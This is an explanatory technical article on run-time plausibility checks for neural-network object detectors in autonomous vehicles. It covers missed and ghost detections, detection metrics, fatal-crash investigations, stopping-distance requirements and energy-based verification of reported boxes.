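# Plausibility verification of neural-network perception in autonomous vehicles, and why missed objects matter

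## What a plausibility check is, and the two kinds of detection error

An autonomous vehicle repeats three tasks many times a second. Its sensors record the surroundings, its perception software turns the recordings into a description of the road, and its control software plans a path and a speed from that description. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) calls these tasks sensing, perception and control. Perception now relies mostly on deep neural networks, programs that learn to recognise a car or a pedestrian from labelled examples instead of following an engineer's rules. The networks outperform older computer vision, but they sometimes report an object that is not there or miss one that is. Plausibility verification checks at run time whether the network's description fits what people already know about roads, objects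 and physics.

### From a sensor frame to a plan

Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how a single frame is processed in version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source project for driving software. By default the frame comes from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Each pulse that bounces back gives a point in space, and together the points form a point cloud. The detector, a neural network named CenterPoint, searches the cloud in a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction. It outputs a list of detected objects, each with a box (with a position, size and orientation), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1.

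The software keeps the entries that score at least 0.35 and drops the rest. Autoware's camera detector, BEVDet, produces the same kind of list from images, with a cut-off of 0.2. According to Autoware's *lidar centerpoint* documentation page, the score is the network's classification confidence and should not be read as a probability, even though Autoware stores it in a field named "existence probability". A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such boxes contain a real object.

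Next, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. A prediction module then extends the objects' paths along the lanes of a map. The planner receives these predictions along with the raw obstacle points and a map of blind spots, so it may still have data on an object that is missing from the object list.

The contents of the list still affect how the vehicle drives. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) shows two cases from recorded drives. In one, a first detection pass misses a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open boot, and the vehicle keeps its speed. In the other, the detector draws one oversized box around some distant vehicles, and the vehicle brakes hard. Needless braking has its own risks, but when the detector misses an object in the vehicle's path, the vehicle keeps driving towards it because the object is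 not on the list.

A miss in one frame may do no harm, because the tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The tracker can't keep an object that the detector has never reported.

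### Counting missed objects and ghosts

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four errors in a detector's output: omitting an object, reporting one that is not there, assigning the wrong class, and making an object too large or too small. Most evaluations reduce these to two. A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. A ghost object, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist, is badly placed, or has the wrong class.

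To count either kind, an evaluator needs a rule for when a reported box *b* and a real object's box *g* belong together. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover jointly:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)=\frac{\operatorname{area}(b\cap g)}{\operatorname{area}(b\cup g)}$$

If a car covers 4 by 2 metres seen from above, and the reported box is the same size but 1 metre too far forward, the two overlap by 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 1.5 metres too far forward, they overlap by 5 square metres and together cover 11, and the IoU falls to about 0.45.

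*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, uses a common procedure. It goes through the reports from the highest score to the lowest and matches each one to the real object it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. Further boxes on the same object count as false positives, and so do boxes that match nothing. Real objects without a match at the end are false negatives. Under this rule the car with the box 1.5 metres out of place counts twice, as a ghost and as a missed object, although the detector plainly responded to something there. Error counts therefore depend partly on where the evaluator draws the line. (With several classes, evaluators usually require the class to agree as well.)

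Suppose a scene has 10 real objects, and the detector makes 9 reports, 8 of which match real objects. The other report is a ghost, and the detector misses two real objects. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 8/10. Precision, the share of reports that match real objects, is 8/9. Some papers instead give the miss rate, which is one minus recall, or 2/10 here.

Changing the score threshold changes both numbers. Suppose the eight matched boxes score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.41, and the ghost scores 0.55. The network has three more candidates below the cut-off of 0.35: a box at 0.28 on one of the two missed objects, and ghosts at 0.31 and 0.24.

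| Score threshold | Reports | Matched | Ghosts | Missed objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 9/10 | 9/12 |
| 0.35 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8/10 | 8/9 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7/10 | 7/7 |

Raising the threshold removes ghosts but creates misses, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold will recover the tenth object, because the network has no box for it at any score.

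Real detectors show the same trade-off. In one street image from *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the detector YOLOv5 missed the pedestrians on the right at a confidence threshold of 80% but found them at 50%. The comparison also included a false pedestrian detection with a confidence of 89%. Removing it by threshold alone would require a threshold above 89%, which would also remove many real pedestrians.

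A developer can choose the threshold based on the most important misses. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) treats every pedestrian in the foreground as safety-critical, and sets the upper limit for the threshold at the value with the lowest foreground miss rate on a validation set (labelled images kept out of training). If that rate is zero, the detector finds every foreground pedestrian in the set at that threshold or any lower one, but it may still miss pedestrians in other images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which Oksuz and colleagues tuned thresholds on images like the training images, then ran the detector with those thresholds on a different driving dataset, where most of its errors were missed objects.

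### Plausible is not the same as correct

*Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) defines the plausibility of a network as the degree to which its outputs agree with established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. The definition leaves out truth because a vehicle on the road has no correct list of objects to compare its detections with. As Cheng and colleagues explain, a run-time check therefore has to rely on indirect signs of a missed object or a ghost (a detected object that isn't there). Such a check can accept a ghost car of normal size in a normal lane, or flag a real overturned truck as implausible.

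A plausibility check can rely on physics. Laser pulses do not pass through a car body, so LiDAR should return no points from directly behind one. *False Positive Removal for 3D Vehicle Detection with Penetrated Point Classifier* (2020) uses this fact to check reported vehicles. If there are points behind a reported vehicle, where it should have blocked the beam, the detection is probably a false positive.

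Temporal checks use the fact that solid objects do not suddenly vanish and reappear. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) shows three consecutive video frames in which a detector finds a car in the first and third but not in the second. The paper's check flags this flicker, and the neighbouring frames provide enough information to fill in the missing box. A temporal check can therefore expose a missed object, as long as the detector reports that object at another time.

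A semantic check relies on what objects are and where they belong. For example, vehicles mostly drive on roads, so Autoware uses a map to remove radar-detected objects outside the drivable area (Autoware, *faraway object detection*). This check can also remove a real car that has left the road.

Cross-sensor checks compare two views of the same scene. Kang and colleagues give a few lines of code that count the boxes from a LiDAR detector that overlap no box from the camera detector. A count above zero means that at least one detector is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The LiDAR box may be a ghost, or the camera detector may have missed a real object. Because the code loops over LiDAR boxes only, it doesn't count objects that only the camera detector found or that both detectors missed.

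Such rules can be short and still useful. Kang and colleagues wrote checks for four applications, including autonomous driving. Each check took at most 60 lines of code, and 88% to 100% of the alerts pointed to real errors. Some of those errors had high confidence scores, so a filter that flags only uncertain outputs would have missed them.

### One component acts, another checks

Engineers call this arrangement a second line of defence, in which a separate function, the verifier, judges the detector's work. The verifier is useful only if it does not fail whenever the detector does. In the scheme that Yatbaz and colleagues describe, it can read the sensor data, the detector's intermediate activity, its final output, or a combination of these. When the verifier finds a fault, it raises an alarm, and the vehicle hands control to a human driver or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as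 a controlled stop. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that such components, which they call safety monitors, should be simple because simple components are easier to make reliable.

Some verifiers also correct the errors they find. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) start from a network's prediction of a car's position, size and heading. They calculate the radar echo that car should produce, allowing for the sides hidden from the radar and the distinctive signal of turning wheels. They then compare this with the measured echo and rotate the predicted box if the fit is poor. On 1,192 frames of real radar data, this improved heading accuracy by about 19% with no change to the network. Because the calculation needs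 a predicted car, it can't check for one the network missed. Keser sees the same limit in any verifier triggered only by the detector's output, and argues for building the check into the network.

### Proofs before deployment and alarms about unfamiliar inputs

In this field, "verification" can also mean formal verification, an attempt to prove, before deployment, that every input to a neural network within a stated range leads to an output that meets a stated condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest between tools for such proofs. One of its problem sets concerns object detection. For a given image, at least one box must keep reporting the same object, with a score above a preset threshold, however the pixels change within a small bound. Proving this rules out a missed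 object in every image within that bound, which no run-time check can do.

Formal verification is hard to scale. The network in that problem set is a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels. A full-HD camera frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The ranges covered are small too, and another problem set, on recognising indoor objects, includes camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs can also be slow. On a group of networks that classify small images, the tool that won the contest did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors robust, concludes that formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models.

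Faster tools would not close the gap entirely. Kang and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover only a test set and small changes to it, whereas a vehicle encounters scenes that nobody has labelled. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs the network with a safety layer simple enough to verify, so that the system can tolerate the network's faults at run time instead of trying to eliminate them at design time. Proofs and plausibility checks work well together because a proof covers the network's behaviour over a range of inputs chosen in advance, and a check covers the frame the vehicle has just recorded.

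Out-of-distribution detection also happens at run time, and is easier to confuse with plausibility checking. It flags inputs that don't resemble the training data. This is useful because a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when the input is unlike anything it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a digit with a probability of at least 0.95 to about 4,000 of them.

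But a strange input is not the same as a wrong output. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data are not always safe, and they want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong predictions those monitors catch. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van on a sunny street, even though such scenes are common in training data.

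A check on the input would find nothing wrong with such a frame, but a plausibility check might flag it if the LiDAR shows a person-sized cluster of points where the camera detector reports nothing.

### The verifier's own errors

A verifier can also make two kinds of error, and the literature calls these false positives and false negatives too. But a "positive" from a verifier is an alarm, whereas a "positive" from a detector is a reported object.

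| | Verifier raises an alarm | Verifier stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is right | False alarm | Correct silence |
| Perception is wrong | Correct alarm | Missed alarm |

When a verifier flags an object that the detector missed, the detector's false negative is therefore a true positive for the verifier. The terms "false alarm" and "missed alarm" avoid this confusion.

Suppose a verifier checks the 9 reports from the earlier scene with 10 real objects and deletes those it finds implausible. It correctly deletes the ghost, but a false alarm makes it delete a real car too. The seven remaining reports all match real objects, so precision rises from 8/9 to 7/7 while recall falls from 8/10 to 7/10. A verifier that can only delete reports can never raise recall. Its score also depends on what the evaluator counts. It has no missed alarms among the nine reports, but two across the whole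 scene, because two real objects were never reported.

This problem has occurred in Autoware. According to Autoware's *detected_object_validation*, its validators remove obvious false positives, and one of them deletes any reported object whose box contains fewer than a minimum number of obstacle points, ten by default. A user's bug report, Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects*, describes how CenterPoint occasionally detected traffic cones but the validator deleted the detections, so the cones became missed objects. The report doesn't give a cause, but it was probably the minimum count, because a cone is small and reflects few laser pulses.

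## Deciding which missed objects are dangerous

When perception misses an object, the object list contains no sign of the error. The planner can then compute a smooth, lawful path straight through the missing object, and no component registers a fault. By contrast, people usually notice a ghost (a detected object that doesn't exist) because it makes the vehicle brake or swerve.

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Failing to Learn* that, for this reason, test drivers flag ghosts more easily than misses, and that the leading detectors of the time produced far more misses than ghosts. A team that relies on its drivers' notes will therefore record ghosts but overlook many misses.

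Most misses are harmless because the object is far away, behind the vehicle or moving away. Crash records give some idea of which misses are dangerous.

### Four fatal crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated four deaths between 2016 and 2019 that researchers on perception failures often cite.

| Crash | Vehicle | Object | Speed at impact | Perception |
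|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Tesla Model S | Truck trailer crossing the road | 74 mph (119 km/h) | No detection |
| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | Uber test vehicle | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle | 39 mph (63 km/h) | Detection 5.6 s before impact, then misjudgement |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Tesla Model X | Crash attenuator | 71 mph (114 km/h) | No detection |
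| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Tesla Model 3 | Truck trailer crossing the road | 69 mph (111 km/h) | No consistent detection |

Only the Uber vehicle was a prototype self-driving car. The Teslas were running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. NTSB named an inattentive driver or operator in the probable cause of all four crashes, so they can't be attributed to detector failure alone. They are still the best public evidence of what a vehicle does when its perception system misses an object.

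At Williston a truck turned left across the Tesla's path. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports no recorded event indicating that the car detected a vehicle or any other object at or just before the crash, and the car did not brake. Tesla had designed the collision-avoidance system to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not crossing traffic. The car could also brake for an object that its camera detected but could not classify, provided the radar detected it too. The investigators calculated that the drivers had about 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

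In the Mountain View crash, the car sped up because its system did not detect an object in its path. Autopilot steered the Model X out of its lane and into the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp, where a crash attenuator (an impact-absorbing cushion) stood in front of a concrete barrier. Cruise control holds the driver's chosen speed when it detects no vehicle ahead. The NTSB found that the car accelerated from about 63 mph to nearly 71 mph in the last five seconds, with no collision warning or emergency braking. Tesla had not designed the system to detect attenuators.

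In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labelled her a vehicle, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Over the next four seconds, her label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, but it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

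The software placed her fully in the vehicle's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. By then the vehicle could not avoid her within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The vehicle had received the data in time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 m/s. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by 5 m/s² per second. Even within those limits, the vehicle could have stopped in roughly 42 metres. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake fully even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

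Whether the pedestrian counts as a missed object depends on the evaluator's matching rule. The detector found her if the rule ignores class, but missed her in every frame if the class must be right, even though the software had a position for her nearly all the time.

In the Delray Beach crash, a truck crossed the road at about 11 mph, and Tesla told investigators that its vision system did not consistently detect and track it. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) adds that the camera and radar detections never matched, and that the car needed the two to agree before it would brake. Requiring agreement filters out false detections but causes the car to miss more real objects. If two sensors each detect 90% of objects and their misses are independent, both will detect only 81%.

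*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveys the same four crashes and concludes that failure to detect obstacles is the recurring fault, though the Tempe crash fits that description only loosely.

### Investigations and recalls in 2025 and 2026

In newer cases too, the sensors missed some objects and the software disregarded others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, after two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Mustang Mach-E drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night.

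NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) explains that Ford designed the cruise control to ignore reported stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because of the risk of false detections at long range. At those speeds, a correct report of a stopped car therefore has no effect on the cruise control. This rule may not fully explain the crashes, since NHTSA also lists poor lighting among the system's limits.

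NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers the same two crashes. The investigators found no braking by the driver or the system, and judged that the conditions were probably beyond what Ford's separate collision-avoidance systems could handle. They also concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

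Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a function meant to recognise when glare or airborne dust has degraded the view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. The regulator found further crashes in Tesla's responses. In each of these, the function failed to recognise the degraded view or warned the driver too late, and the driving software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

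Engineers call this pattern a common-cause failure because one cause, here poor visibility, makes both the detector and its safeguard fail. Tesla estimated that an updated version of the function might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still open in July 2026.

Driverless vehicles have hit less familiar objects, such as chains and gates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which concerns software in 1,212 vehicles, refers to 16 collisions with these and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system either detected or responded to the object, so it is unclear how many of the objects the system missed.

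Two recalls from 2026 look more like misjudgements than missed objects. NHTSA (2026) describes Waymo software that could let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water, and the slowing suggests that the system had detected something. The other recall involves vehicles that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed (NHTSA, 2026).

### What ghosts cost

Ghosts can cause collisions too, mostly by making a vehicle brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. The nearest official figure comes from Uber's test fleet, for which the NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB did not link these to ghosts, and drivers also hit cars that brake for good reasons, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many of the 25 a better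 detector would have prevented.

A rough calculation suggests that missing a real object can lead to a higher-speed impact than braking for a ghost. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h brakes to a stop for a ghost, slowing by 6 m/s every second. Another car follows one second behind, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The cars collide with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. If the vehicle instead misses a real stationary object and never brakes, it hits the object at 50 km/h.

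The ghost also causes harm only if someone is following closely and the braking lasts, whereas a missed object in the vehicle's path can cause harm without either condition. If the ghost disappears after half a second, the vehicle has slowed by about 11 km/h, and the driver behind has time to respond.

But ghosts have an indirect cost that the record documents better. Uber suppressed braking for a second because of false alarms, and Ford's cruise control ignores stationary objects at high speed because of false detections. In each case the engineers protected the vehicle from ghosts by making it slower to react, or unable to react, to real objects. A developer who reduces ghosts can remove such safeguards, so better precision can indirectly prevent the kind of crash that misses cause. (How to weigh these costs when a verifier raises an alarm is a separate problem, which depends on how the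 vehicle responds.)

### Turning "do not miss objects" into a requirement

No detector can detect every object, so a testable requirement has to specify where objects must be detected, which kinds of objects count, and how long a miss may last.

The place is the safety zone, the region in which the vehicle could hit an undetected object before it manages to stop. Bansal and colleagues define the risk through time: an obstacle matters if the places it could reach overlap the places the vehicle could reach within the vehicle's stopping time. For a stationary object straight ahead, this reduces to the stopping distance

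$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t*<sub>delay</sub> is the time between detection and braking, and *a* is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds uses up 6.9 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.1 metres, so the vehicle needs about 23 metres in all.

Now suppose the object first becomes visible at 30 metres. The vehicle has 7 metres to spare, which it covers in half a second:

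$$t_{\text{miss}} = \frac{d_{\text{visible}} - d_{\text{stop}}}{v} = \frac{30 - 23}{13.9} \approx 0.5\ \text{s}$$

A detector that runs at 10 Hz processes ten frames a second. It can miss the object in five frames and still leave room to stop, as long as it detects the object in the sixth. If the tracker needs three detections in a row before it passes an object on, the detector can miss the object in only three frames.

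This allowance shrinks quickly as speed rises:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance to spare from 30 m | Frames the detector may miss at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 20 m | 24 |
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 14 m | 12 |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 7 m | 5 |
| 55 km/h | 27 m | 3 m | 1 |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | none | none |

A perfect detector would not prevent the collision at 60 km/h, and the vehicle should have been driving more slowly. The same is true at 50 km/h if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², because stopping then takes 31 metres.

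In an example from Ramanagopal and colleagues, a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector finds it ten frames late, perhaps after a collision. In the worked example, the vehicle hits a stationary object at about 33 km/h if the detector misses the object for ten frames instead of five.

The safety zone also extends to the sides of the vehicle's path, because a pedestrian can walk into the path while the vehicle is stopping. From 50 km/h the vehicle takes 2.8 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 4 metres in that time. Someone standing on the pavement 4 metres from the path can therefore be inside the zone.

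On a motorway the zone can extend beyond the detector's range. The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and would have needed about 110 metres to stop with the delay and braking assumed above. A vehicle that depended on Autoware's default detector, which has a range of 76.8 metres, could stop in time only if it was travelling at about 99 km/h or less and the detector always picked up the object in the first frame after it came within range.

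Other traffic can shorten the view further. According to the NTSB, in both BlueCruise crashes a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before impact. A vehicle following two seconds behind another at 120 km/h is 67 metres back, so an obstacle that the leading car hides until the last moment may appear well inside the stopping distance.

A test set that labels only cars, pedestrians and cyclists would record no error for a missed crash attenuator, chain or gate. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that the US programme for rating new cars extend its collision-avoidance tests to roadside safety hardware, crossing vehicles and other common obstacles. At the time, the programme tested only with vehicle targets, at up to 45 mph.

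It is safer to require the system to detect any solid object in the way, and to use classes only to make the requirements stricter. A pedestrian may need a wider zone than a bollard because a pedestrian can walk into the road. The Tempe crash suggests that the software must also keep what it has already measured about an object's movement when the object's class is uncertain.

The full requirement for the worked example might read as follows. On a dry road at up to 50 km/h, the detector must report any solid object in the safety zone that rises more than 10 centimetres above the road and that the vehicle can't pass beneath. If the object comes into view at 30 metres or more, the detector must report it by the sixth frame, under any class, and the object's position and velocity must be retained if its class changes.

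An engineer can test this by labelling recorded encounters and counting the frames between an object's first appearance and its first report. For objects that first appear within 30 metres, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, the planner has to create the margin by slowing the car wherever the view is blocked.

### Why average scores hide dangerous misses

Most benchmarks summarise a detector by its average precision, which is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score threshold varies. With several classes, the results are averaged. Ramanagopal and colleagues, for example, measured average precisions of 0.50, 0.66 and 0.80 for three detectors on street scenes from a video game. These figures rank the detectors, but a missed car in the vehicle's path lowers them no more than a missed car parked across the road.

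Ramanagopal and colleagues left objects less than 25 pixels high out of the average, in line with the widely used KITTI benchmark. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall is 25 pixels high at a distance of 42 metres. To stop in time from more than about 70 km/h, a vehicle with the braking assumed above must detect the car from farther away, when it is still too small to be included in the average.

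A weighted recall corrects for the first of these problems:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the detector found object *i* and 0 if it didn't, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the object's weight. The simplest choice is a weight of 1 inside the safety zone and 0 outside. Suppose a test set has 1,000 objects, 20 of them in the zone. One detector misses 10 distant objects outside the zone, and another misses 10 objects inside it. Both have an ordinary recall of 99%, but in the zone the first detector's recall is 100% and the second's is 50%.

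The foreground miss rate from *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* uses the same idea but replaces the zone with the foreground. It is easier to compute because it needs no speeds or braking distances, but a fixed foreground doesn't grow as the vehicle goes faster.

Weighting misses by location still does not account for how long each miss lasts. Suppose 100 objects pass through the zone and each is visible for 20 frames, giving a detector 2,000 chances to detect an object. Two detectors each miss 200 of these, so both have a recall of 90%. The first misses every object in two scattered frames. The second detects 90 objects in every frame and never detects the other ten. If a miss may last up to five frames, the first detector passes in all 100 encounters and the second fails in ten. The share of encounters in which a miss exceeds this limit distinguishes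 the two detectors and corresponds directly to the requirement.

Planner-centric metrics measure the consequences of an error instead. The evaluator runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the labelled objects *O* and once with the detector's list *Ô*, and compares the plans. If the planner assigns a probability *p<sub>t</sub>* to each position the vehicle might take at time *t*, the difference can be expressed as a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

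$$D = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid O)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot \mid \hat{O})\big)$$

A missed car behind the vehicle barely changes the plan and adds little to *D*. The plan changes much more if the system misses a car ahead or if a falsely detected object makes the planner brake. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to weight objects by hand, but can't tell a needless stop from a collision using *D* alone.

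The result also depends on the quality of the planner. Uber's software disregarded objects labelled "other" unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. Deleting the pedestrian at Tempe from the object list would have changed its plan very little until about 1.5 seconds before impact. An evaluator who used that planner for both runs would therefore have scored several seconds of missing her as nearly harmless.

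## Checking the objects the network reports

Most plausibility checks begin with the detector's object list. The verifier compares each reported object with other sensor data or with general knowledge about such objects, then keeps, corrects, flags or deletes it. This output-triggered verifier is easy to add to an existing vehicle because it requires neither retraining the detector nor examining its internals.

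Checking the objects a network reports is best suited to catching ghosts, which are reported objects that don't exist. It can also affect the problem of missed objects, mostly making it worse, because of how these verifiers work.

### Fitting a model car to a reported box

The detector MonoRUn estimates the position, size and orientation of cars from a single camera image. Depth is hard to judge from one image, so a camera-only detector can place the box it draws around a car well away from the car or in the air. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) checks MonoRUn's boxes against LiDAR points and against the output of a second network, Mask R-CNN, which marks the pixels belonging to each object in an image.

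Their verifier gives each box an energy, a number that is zero when the box fits what is known about cars and grows as the fit gets worse. (It has nothing to do with physical energy.) The total is a weighted sum of four terms, for silhouette, shape fit, height and tilt:

$$E = \alpha_0 E_{\text{sil}} + \alpha_1 E_{\text{fit}} + \alpha_2 E_{\text{height}} + \alpha_3 E_{\text{tilt}}$$

The shape fit compares the LiDAR points inside the box with the surface of a model car. The model starts as an average of many computer-drawn cars, and five numbers adjust its shape. For each of the *N* points *x<sub>i</sub>*, the verifier looks up the distance Φ to the model's surface, and then it averages:

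$$E_{\text{fit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho\big(\Phi(x_i)^2\big)$$

The function ρ leaves small values unchanged and dampens large ones, so a few stray points can't determine the result. The term is close to zero if the points lie on a car's bodywork and larger if they come from a hedge, because the model can't lie close to all of the hedge's points.

For the silhouette term, the verifier projects the model car onto the camera image and compares its outline with the pixels that Mask R-CNN assigned to the car. Each pixel contributes

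$$-\ln\big(p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)\big)$$

to an average, where *p* is Mask R-CNN's probability that the pixel belongs to the object, and π is close to 1 where the projected model covers the pixel and close to 0 elsewhere. With *p* = 0.95 and π = 0.98, the pixel contributes about 0.07. If the model covers a pixel that Mask R-CNN assigns to the background, with *p* = 0.05, the contribution is about 2.7.

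The other two terms encode the fact that cars stand on their wheels. The verifier fits a plane to the road surface. For a box of height *h* whose centre is at height *z*, above a road at height *g*, the height term is

$$E_{\text{height}} = \left(z - \tfrac{h}{2} - g\right)^2$$

and for a box that leans by an angle θ from the perpendicular to the road, the tilt term is

$$E_{\text{tilt}} = (1 - \cos\theta)^2$$

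Suppose MonoRUn reports a car 1.5 metres tall whose centre is 1.75 metres above a level road. The underside of the box is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 metre above the road, so the height energy is 1² = 1. This exceeds the cut-off of 0.5, so the verifier rejects the box as a ghost without further checks.

A box that floats half a metre above the ground has an energy of 0.25 and passes, since the limit is about 0.71 metres. The tilt term is even laxer, because a box has to lean by more than 73 degrees to fail if the same cut-off applies unweighted. These two terms are quick to compute and, along with simple tests of the box's dimensions and the number of LiDAR points inside it, remove absurd boxes early. A ghost that stands upright on the road passes both terms, so the verifier has to detect it by its shape.

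Boxes that survive go through two rounds of optimisation. In the first, the verifier shifts, turns and reshapes the model car until the total energy reaches a local minimum. It adjusts twelve numbers: three for position, four for orientation and five for shape. In this round, the shape fit has a weight of 10, each ground term 5 and the silhouette 0.5. A real car usually ends up with a low energy, but the model is flexible enough to fit some other objects, such as a truck in the paper that the detector had labelled a car.

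The second round is meant to expose such false fits. The verifier cuts the weight of the shape fit to 0.1 and raises the weight of the tilt to 10,000, so even a 10-degree lean adds 2.3 to the energy. This pushes the model upright and onto the road. A model that already matched a real car hardly moves, but one that matched a truck only by hovering or leaning loses that match, and its shape energy rises. The verifier then evaluates the box by its final shape energy.

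Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.5 by experiment. They took labelled boxes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, displaced some at random, lifted others off the ground, and picked a value that caught most of the altered boxes. Real ghosts may not look like randomly displaced boxes, so a developer would benefit from repeating the experiment with the detector's own errors.

The test used a different dataset, the KITTI benchmark. For cars in KITTI's easy category, the filter raised average precision well above MonoRUn's, whether or not MonoRUn had used LiDAR data in training. Vivekanandan and colleagues also report fewer missed cars than with MonoRUn alone. Deleting boxes can't recover a missed car, so perhaps the optimisation moved some badly placed boxes far enough to match real cars.

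The verifier is too slow to use on the road in its current form. It needs 680 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 9.4 metres. Checking ten cars in turn would take nearly seven seconds. Adjusting the model's shape takes 70% of the time, and the paper suggests moving the distance calculations to a graphics processor.

The check also covers only objects within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. With the delay and braking assumed in the stopping-distance example, a vehicle can stop within 30 metres from speeds up to about 58 km/h. If it waited 680 milliseconds for the verifier before braking, that maximum would fall to about 47 km/h.

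### Looking for wheels and arms

A verifier can also work from the camera image alone. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe et al., 2023) checks whether a reported box contains the parts the reported object should have.

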